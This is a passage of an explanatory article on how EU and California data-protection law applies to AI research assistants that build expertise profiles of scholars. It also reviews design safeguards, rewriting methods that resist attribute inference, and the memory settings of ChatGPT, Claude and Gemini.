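Opinions are easier to classify. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered comments that a failed bank's former shareholders and creditors had submitted to an EU agency. The Court held that personal opinions express a person's thinking and are therefore necessarily closely linked to that person, so there was no need to examine their content, purpose or effect. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but by the same reasoning, Duarte's published view that a forecast needs an error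 range is information about her.

The profile is the clearest example of personal data, because an inference about Duarte's knowledge closely resembles an examiner's comment, which *Nowak* held to be personal data. *Nowak* also established that the same information can be personal data about several people. When Duarte uploads a paper she wrote with a statistician, she also supplies information about him, and her consent doesn't cover him.

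A company can't always avoid these duties by deleting names. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice accepted that data without names may not be personal data for a recipient who has no way to identify the people concerned. But a recipient could probably still identify Duarte from a description of her research. Even if the recipient couldn't, the company that collected her data would have to tell her it was passing the data on.

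### One assistant in three situations

The company's duties depend partly on how its assistant gets Duarte's papers. The table shows the most likely legal bases and the deadlines for informing her.

| Situation | Likely legal basis | Deadline for informing Duarte |
|---|---|---|
| She uploads her papers | Consent, or a contract for a personalised service | When she uploads them |
| The assistant looks them up when she signs in | Consent or legitimate interests | Its first communication with her |
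| The company profiles her for other people | Legitimate interests | One month, or when it first shows someone the profile, if sooner |

Consent is one of six legal bases in the GDPR. It must be specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A company that relied on consent could not use a clause like the one Academia.edu introduced in September 2025, which members could not revoke. A contract is a suitable basis only if the processing is necessary to perform it. If the assistant works without a profile, the company will struggle to show that profiling is necessary, unless personalisation is the service Duarte signed up for.

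To rely on legitimate interests, a company must weigh its own interests, or those of others, against the researcher's. The company has a fairly good case if its assistant looks up her papers to improve its answers to her, because the papers are public, professional and used for her benefit. The case is weaker if the assistant profiles her for strangers, and much weaker if it also compiles a dossier about her family. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a public university would normally need to show that its expert directory serves a task in the public interest.

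When a company gets personal data from somewhere other than the person, Article 14 requires it to tell them its purposes, its legal basis, the source of the data, who will receive the data and what rights they have. One exception covers cases where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company can hardly use it for a signed-in user, because it can show the information on screen. The operator of an index of millions of authors has a stronger case than a university that has its employees' email addresses. An organization that relies on the exception must still protect people's interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information, though a website notice helps only people who think to look for it.

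Article 25 of the GDPR also applies to public directories. It requires a controller to ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". Read literally, this suggests that a university should let researchers choose whether profiles inferred from their papers are made public, even though anyone can read the papers.

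### Seeing, correcting and objecting

Duarte can ask any controller whether it holds data about her and get a free copy, normally within a month. The copy is useful if her profile consists of sentences, but she would learn almost nothing from an embedding. The GDPR requires controllers to reply in an intelligible form, so she could reasonably ask what the embedding's numbers represent, but the regulation doesn't specify how to explain them.

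A researcher can also have inaccurate data about her corrected. While the company checks a disputed statement, she can ask it not to use the statement. The company must pass any correction on to those who received the original, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

*Nowak* limits what counts as inaccurate. The Court of Justice said that an exam candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers afterwards, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and the errors show what the candidate knew at the time. A candidate could, however, correct a record that contained someone else's answers.

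The same distinction would help Duarte with some errors more than others. She has a strong case for correction if her profile includes papers by another I. Duarte, since this resembles a file of mixed-up scripts. A profile meant to show how she works now is also inaccurate if it includes her abandoned thesis method, though a history of her research could accurately include it. MyScholarQA's careful wording could make a misleading claim harder to correct, because "Your papers do not use machine learning" is true of her papers.

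The right to complete incomplete data may be more useful for this kind of error. Duarte could ask the company to add a statement that she has taught neural networks, without proving that any existing sentence is false.

A researcher can object to profiling based on legitimate interests or a public task, for reasons specific to her situation. The controller must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. If it uses the profile for direct marketing, such as choosing which subscription to advertise to her, she can stop that use without giving a reason. The right to object doesn't apply to profiling based on consent or a contract, so she would have to withdraw her consent or end the contract instead.

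### Sensitive traits and automated decisions

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal certain sensitive characteristics, including ethnic origin, political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the prohibition covers data that reveal such characteristics only indirectly, and in 2023 that it applies whether or not the information is correct. First language isn't on the list, but a guess about Duarte's could fall under Article 9 if it suggested an ethnic origin.

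The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". If Duarte has argued in print that governments should spend more on flood defences, an assistant could probably record that view. It would have a weaker case for inferring which party she supports from several such papers, because she has never published that. MyScholarQA's category for ethical, political and philosophical commitments therefore carries more legal risk than its categories for methods or writing style.

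Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Automatically rejecting Duarte's job application probably has such an effect, but skipping the definition of a catchment does not. The law allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, Duarte can demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

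Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It does not apply when a hiring committee reads a researcher's profile and then makes its own decision, but it may apply when the committee merely approves the software's ranking. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where lenders relied heavily on it. An expertise score that determined which applicants a committee considered could fall under the same rule.

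### Research and academic expression

The GDPR gives researchers who study profiling more freedom than companies that sell it. It treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, and relaxes the duty to inform people if informing them would seriously impair the research. Member states may also limit the rights of access, correction and objection where those rights would seriously impair the research. Researchers still need safeguards, and must work without identifiable data if they can.

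An assistant doesn't qualify for the research exemptions just because its users are scientists. If a university profiles its staff both to test a new method and to run a public directory, the exemptions apply only to the profiling done for the test.

Article 85 separately requires member states to provide exemptions for academic expression where needed to protect freedom of speech. Depending on the country, a historian who writes critically about Duarte's early work may therefore not have to give her the usual chance to object. A private profile used to adjust an assistant's vocabulary would be hard to describe as academic expression, though a published comparison of hydrologists' methods might qualify.

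### The Digital Omnibus

The rules could change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the privacy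 campaign group noyb. In mid-November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the package as a proposal.

The dispute over the definition matters more when a company receives Duarte's profile without her name than when an assistant looks her up by name, because the assistant has plainly identified her.

Some of the other changes could affect all three situations. In *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* (2026), noyb says that the Council's text would generally presume a legitimate interest whenever a company processes personal data in the context of AI. White describes the change more mildly, as clarifying the legal basis for AI training data. It reverses the Council's April draft, which rejected a similar article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. If noyb's reading is right, a company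 that profiles Duarte for other people would no longer have to do much to show that its interest is legitimate. The text still refers to the right to object.

The Council also wants to relax the duty to inform people in some "low risk" situations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Companies might argue that inferring a hydrologist's vocabulary is low risk. The Council supports an exception, with added safeguards, for sensitive data used to develop and operate AI, and some new exemptions for research. During the negotiations, the Council's presidency proposed defining research by principles that include independence, use of a method and contribution to the public interest, according to a Council of the EU document. A commercial literature assistant would probably struggle to meet these principles.

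The Commission also proposed changing Article 22, but a Council draft dropped those changes in early 2026 (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

### California's different approach

If Duarte moved to California, the main law would be the California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds and so leaves out most universities. Under the act, publicly available information doesn't count as personal information. Since 2023, this has included information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. Most published papers would qualify, so a company could collect Duarte's papers with few of the duties it would have in Europe.

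However, the Act's definition of personal information includes inferences used to create a profile of someone's characteristics, and it names preferences, abilities and aptitudes. This wording describes an expertise profile more directly than the GDPR does.

In March 2022, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in an opinion that people can see the inferences a business has generated about them, even if it drew them from public sources. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, so Duarte could learn that an assistant rated her a beginner in machine learning without learning how it calculated the rating.

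The opinion carries weight but doesn't bind the courts. It was written when the public-information exclusion covered only government records, so a company could argue that today's broader exclusion protects inferences drawn entirely from published papers. But the profile probably still counts as new information, because Duarte published her papers, not the company's opinion of her.

Later changes to California law mostly strengthen a researcher's position. Since 2023, Californians have been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it, which makes it harder to argue that a profile stored as numbers isn't personal information. New regulations on automated decisions in areas such as employment took effect in January 2026, and businesses already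 automating such decisions have until January 2027 to comply. However, the right to deletion covers only information collected from the person, so it may not cover an inference the company made itself.

### Would a right to reasonable inferences help?

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics at Oxford, argued in their 2019 article *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that European law protects people poorly against the conclusions companies draw about them. It gives people less control over what others infer from their data than over the data they supply. In *Nowak*, for example, the Court said an examiner's comment could be inaccurate if it recorded the examiner's evaluation incorrectly, but did not give candidates a right to have the evaluation itself reconsidered.

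Wachter and Mittelstadt would require companies to justify high-risk inferences before using them. They define high-risk inferences as those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. A company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to its purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

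This would be an improvement for a hiring tool. The company would have to explain why a publication list is a fair basis for judging what Duarte knows about neural networks, and show evidence that its method works. It would not be enough to show that the tool's conclusions agree with her papers or with an LLM judge.

There are good objections. "Reasonable" is vague, and regulators would have to judge statistical methods in fields they don't know well. Companies would claim that their methods are trade secrets. A company might also pass the test with a method that is reliable on average but wrong about Duarte. Checking accuracy might require the company to collect more personal information, such as teaching records. People constantly form opinions of scholars from their work, so a broad right to challenge those opinions could interfere with criticism and free speech.

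Some lawyers would add that the GDPR's principles of fairness and accuracy already cover much of this. Guidelines on profiling that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 partly support this view, since they apply the right of correction to the profile as well as to the data behind it. But they also give the example of a patient whom a computer classifies as likely to develop heart disease. Even if the patient never develops it, the classification was not necessarily inaccurate, because it only stated a probability.

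### When a wrong label looks harmless

Suppose a commercial directory labels Duarte a "novice in machine learning" because she has published nothing on the subject. If she complains, the company can reply that the label correctly records the software's estimate, just as an examiner's comment records an opinion. She could still ask the company to add her teaching experience, and a cautious company would probably change the label. But she may not know about the label, because she might never open the notice or the company might claim that informing every scholar would take disproportionate effort.

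Most of the stronger protections wouldn't apply. The label reveals nothing sensitive and need not lead to an automated decision with a significant effect. Even the right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose might not cover the label, since it looks neither private nor damaging. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but regulators must consider how serious the violation was and how much damage it did. Duarte could claim compensation only if a violation had harmed her, which would be difficult to prove. A flood agency searching the directory for someone who understands neural networks would not see her name, and she would never learn that she had missed an invitation.

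## How can an assistant personalise while exposing less?

Legal rights over a profile mostly help after a company has made one and the researcher has found out about it. Designers can act earlier by limiting what an assistant collects, infers and keeps. Several safeguards do this, but each addresses only some of the risks.

### What goes into the profile

If Ines Duarte chooses which papers the assistant reads, she can keep out the work of other people named I. Duarte, fake papers published in her name, and the thesis that used a method she has since abandoned. But she can't predict everything a model will infer from the papers she chooses. Any paper she leaves out is still online for other systems to read, and her co-authors have no say in which ones she includes.

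Showing the evidence for each inference helps a researcher catch claims that her papers don't support. It helps less with intrusive claims. One profile in MyScholarQA's test data suggested a non-native English background and cited awkward phrasing as evidence. That phrasing may well have been in the papers, and citing it can make such a guess more convincing.

Editing limits the damage from errors Duarte notices. MyScholarQA also lets users switch off inferences so that later suggestions don't use them. However, if Duarte can switch an inference back on, the system must still be storing it.

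A designer can also stop the model from inferring some traits. A literature assistant hardly needs MyScholarQA's category for ethical and political commitments, although dropping the whole category would also remove Duarte's view that forecasts need error ranges. Removing categories isn't enough, because the guess about first language appeared in a description of writing style. A better rule would ban particular traits anywhere in the profile, and a second model could check the finished profile for them. This would still miss some traits that are only implied. For example, saying that a historian writes mainly for one church's magazine suggests the historian's religion.

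### What the assistant keeps

Deleting a profile soon after use reduces what a hacker, a new owner or a court order could expose later. It doesn't protect Duarte while the profile exists, and it can't retrieve anything the assistant has already sent elsewhere. After every session, a company could delete a profile based on papers, since Balepur and colleagues report that MyScholarQA can write a new one in about three minutes. Duarte's corrections would be deleted too, unless she could download the corrected profile and supply it again next time. A profile with 25 inferences of about 23 words each would be only about 580 words long, not counting the evidence.

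Processing on the user's device keeps the profile away from the company that runs the assistant. MyScholarQA's design suggests how this could work, because the steps that write the report don't need the profile. A program on Duarte's laptop could hold the profile, propose actions and send only those she approved. The actions would still reveal something, since a proposal to compare neural networks with Bayesian models of small mountain catchments would nearly identify her. A model small enough for a laptop would also probably make more mistakes than the large ones that Balepur and colleagues tested. Because her papers are public, the company could still rebuild much of the profile from her name alone.

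A generic mode answers the question without a profile. This prevents errors caused by the profile, but the company may still store the question, which can reveal more than any paper. Duarte's answers may lose little quality in generic mode, since the researchers in *DRACULA* chose generic actions more often than actions based on papers.

### What users wanted, and how much work it took

Users wanted to understand MyScholarQA, and one of the five students who tried the early version asked for a system "as transparent as possible". In later interviews, users often wanted to describe themselves once and have the system remember. Many deep research agents ask follow-up questions before they start, and the users Balepur and colleagues surveyed disliked explaining their needs again for every report. One interviewee wanted a switch to control when MyScholarQA proposed actions.

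Having some control also made people want more. Interviewees asked to see more actions, add their own, emphasise some over others and filter the papers. One wanted to watch what the system learned about them over time.

Reviewing a profile takes time. The interviews allowed about 45 minutes for it, or nearly two minutes per inference, though thinking aloud probably slowed people down. Balepur and colleagues paid participants $30 to $40 an hour, so each person's review cost between $22.50 and $30. If a corrected profile saved Duarte three minutes on each report, she would need 15 reports to make up the 45 minutes. That could be worthwhile for someone who uses the assistant every week, but not for someone who tries it twice.

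Balepur and colleagues found that users accepted more work at the start because a report takes minutes to produce and a bad one wastes that time. But the survey and interview participants already used deep research agents, so they may be unusually patient with them.

An assistant could spread out the work by asking Duarte to check only the inferences that affect her current question. But a guess about her first language might then stay in her profile for years without ever coming up for review. It would be safer to show her the most sensitive inferences first and leave the ones about vocabulary until they affect a question she asks.

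### The privacy cost of learning from choices

*DRACULA* suggested that a user's past choices are a better guide than their papers, since the choices led to more popular actions. One of the five students had earlier said that "papers matter most" among the things a system could know about a user. If quality were all that mattered, an assistant should learn from Duarte's past choices and ignore her papers.

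A researcher's papers contain only what she decided to make public. A log of her questions to an assistant could show what she is working on before she publishes it, whose grant application she is reviewing and which basic ideas she doesn't understand. The suggested actions she rejected would add to this, because they show what she considers irrelevant or already knows. Someone who stole a profile based on her papers would get little they couldn't have worked out by reading them, whereas the log might be the only record of the information in it.

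Generic actions are the better baseline for deciding whether the log is worth keeping, because they need neither papers nor a log. Using past choices did only four percentage points better, or one more wanted action in every 25. With four actions per question, Duarte would get one extra wanted action about every six questions, and the true gain could be close to zero. That is a small benefit for keeping a permanent record of her questions, though a better model might learn more from the same log.

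The assistant could keep some of the benefit by turning the log into a few rules that Duarte can read, such as "Prefers comparisons of methods to lists of open problems", and then deleting the log. GPT-5 predicted researchers' choices somewhat less well from such rules than from the choices themselves, but the rules would expose far less. It could also store the log only on her laptop. Local storage is much more useful here than for a profile based on papers, because the company couldn't rebuild the log from public sources.

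### Removing style from a person's writing

Another approach is to change the text before the assistant learns from it. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, tested this on the tweets of 250 people, taken from a benchmark also used to test personalised titles. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each person's past tweets in formal prose and removed or generalised five kinds of revealing detail. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked for any that remained, and Claude rewrote the histories that Gemini flagged.

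| Revealing detail | Histories containing it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and informal style | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Personal life | 81.6% | 48.4% |
| Specialised references | 66.0% | 3.2% |
| Cultural references | 62.0% | 2.8% |
| Age and demographic clues | 18.8% | 11.6% |

Arefin and Hammad write that the process almost completely removed four of the five kinds of clue, but their figures support this for only three. Nearly half the histories still contained details of the person's life. The researchers also didn't try to identify anyone from the rewritten tweets, so their results show how many clues disappeared but don't establish how much safer the writers became.

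To measure the loss of quality, Arefin and Hammad had Claude rephrase a new tweet in the style of each person's history. Two LLM judges then decided whether Claude's version or the real tweet suited the person better. They picked Claude's version 49.7% of the time with the original histories, so it was about as convincing as the real tweet, but 13.0% of the time with the rewritten histories.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the judges disagreed. After the rewriting, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Claude's version 22.4% of the time, but GPT-4.1 picked it 3.6% of the time. A small test with 15 postgraduate students also found a drop. When Claude was given the original text, five students thought its reply sounded more like the person, seven chose the real reply and three chose both. When Claude was given the rewritten text, 14 chose the real reply and none chose Claude's.

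These losses matter most for an assistant that writes in Duarte's voice, which a literature assistant doesn't need to do. The judges found that 94.8% of the rewritten histories kept their meaning, but they compared one-sentence summaries of the context, so a history could pass even if it had lost important details. The process also replaced specialised references with broad ones. For Duarte, that could turn "Bayesian models of small mountain catchments" into "statistical models of rivers", which would protect her better but tell the assistant much less about her work.

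### Rewriting text to prevent guesses

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a more selective method in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*. A language model works out why someone is writing and lists the clues that together reveal each personal trait. It then removes or blurs only the clues that don't serve the writer's purpose. If Duarte complained on a forum about her home insurance, the model might keep the complaint but take out the name of the river behind her house.

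Shen and colleagues tested the method on Reddit-style posts by having another model guess eight traits. On one dataset, correct guesses fell from 65.0% to 35.3%, while the altered text scored 0.923 for readability, accuracy and similarity to the original, compared with 1 for the original itself. The effect varied widely by trait. Correct guesses fell from 59.3% to 9.8% for location but only from 89.0% to 73.2% for gender, and they rose slightly for income, from 73.6% to 74.5%.

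Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with a different rewriting method. GPT-4o's accuracy in guessing traits of the writers of synthetic comments fell from 71% to 27%. They note that traits with only a few possible values, such as gender and income level, are hard to protect this way. A model with no useful clues can still often guess correctly between two answers.

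Neither kind of rewriting can hide the author of a published paper. The journal, libraries and search engines all have copies with Duarte's name on the first page, and she can't change them. If she removed her name from the copy she gave to an assistant and rewrote the text, a search for its findings would probably still lead to the original. Changing the style would help even less, because her research topic can identify her however she describes it.

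Rewriting makes more sense for text that doesn't carry her name, such as a peer review, an interview or a question to an assistant. Even then, she has to give the original to the model that rewrites it. If that model runs on a company's servers, protecting the text from later readers means exposing it to one more company.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

Most researchers use general assistants, which build profiles mainly from conversations, so the assistants' settings matter even to someone who has never uploaded a paper. The table summarises how memory works in the three companies' assistants, based on the companies' instructions and recent reporting.

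| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Chats, files and connected apps | Chats and tasks | Chats and connected apps |
| What the user can see | A summary that may leave things out | A list of topics to open and edit | An editable summary |
| Sensitive traits | Memory may include them if the user shares them | Not saved by default | The summary can include health |
| Deleting a chat | May leave a separate memory | Leaves the memory | May leave the same information in a connected app |

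According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a piece of information but doesn't delete it. To remove a saved memory fully, the user must delete both the memory and the chat it came from, along with any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Turning memory off doesn't delete existing chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

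ChatGPT can also show which chats, files or emails contributed to an answer. This is its closest feature to MyScholarQA's citations, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* similarly warns that Gemini may wrongly display the label for saved information. Users therefore can't rely on the list or the label to prove that an assistant ignored something.

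OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a web search, so some of what it has stored about Duarte could reach a search engine. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and memories to improve its models unless the user turns this off. Deleting a memory later wouldn't change a model already trained on it.

Anthropic is stricter about which categories of information Claude saves. According to its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude doesn't save information about topics such as health, ethnicity, religion or politics unless the user opts in, and it never saves immigration status or criminal history. This default is useful because it applies even to people who never open the settings. The page doesn't mention first language, though Anthropic says the rule also covers "other similar areas".

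Claude's users can pause memory, which keeps existing memories, or reset it, which deletes them all. They can also turn memory off for a single chat, but only before sending the first message. Researchers with a university account have less control. If the university turns memory off for everyone, Claude keeps their existing memories but stops using them, and members can't view or delete them until the university turns memory back on.

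Google added its Memory summary in November 2026. It was officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it also worked on a free account elsewhere. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) found no single button for deleting everything. A user has to turn off memory, delete the chats and turn off the setting that saves activity. Even with that setting off, Google keeps conversations for up to 72 hours.

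Ellis also tried removing one fact, that she had two cats. Gemini could no longer give the number, but it kept a record that she had changed something about cats. That record is harmless, but if Duarte removed a guess about her first language, a note that she had changed something about her language would preserve part of what she wanted to delete.

All three assistants offer some kind of generic mode, but the details differ. ChatGPT has an unpersonalised temporary chat that neither uses nor creates memories. According to Google's instructions from March 2026, if a user turned off personalisation for one Gemini chat, Gemini could still save that chat and use it to personalise another. To keep a chat from affecting later answers, the user had to use a temporary chat.

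### People who never opened an account

None of these controls helps people who don't use the assistant, and assistants remember such people too. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers, and Google's instructions mention insights about the "people in your world". In Anthropic's example, Claude drafts an update for a user's manager, already knowing who the manager is and how they like updates written. The user can read and correct what Claude remembers about the manager, but the manager can't and may not know it exists. If one of Duarte's co-authors complained to an assistant that she was slow to reply, the complaint could affect every email the assistant later helped them write to her.

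Companies could treat named people who aren't users as they treat sensitive topics, and save nothing about them unless the user asks. This would make assistants less convenient, since the draft for the manager depends on the stored description. As a compromise, they could keep practical facts, such as the manager's name and preferred format, but not judgements about character, health or ability, and delete these facts when the project ends.

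A third party also needs a way to complain without opening an account. Google's Gemini privacy guide (Google, 2026) includes a question on how to object to data processing or have inaccurate data in Gemini's answers corrected. Such a procedure is useful, but Duarte could use it only if she knew what Gemini had said about her, and other people's chats are private. Notifying people works better for public directories, whose operators know whom they have listed and can usually find an email address.

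A shared opt-out list could save researchers from writing to every company. Duarte could record once that she doesn't want anyone to simulate her or infer her opinions, and services could check the list before profiling scholars. The list would have to contain her name and enough detail to tell her apart from the other I. Duarte, so it would itself be a small public profile. It would also need legal force, because the companies most likely to ignore it are those that profit from the profiles. Even a binding list would do little about an individual who downloads a model and runs it at home, since nobody else would know the profile existed.
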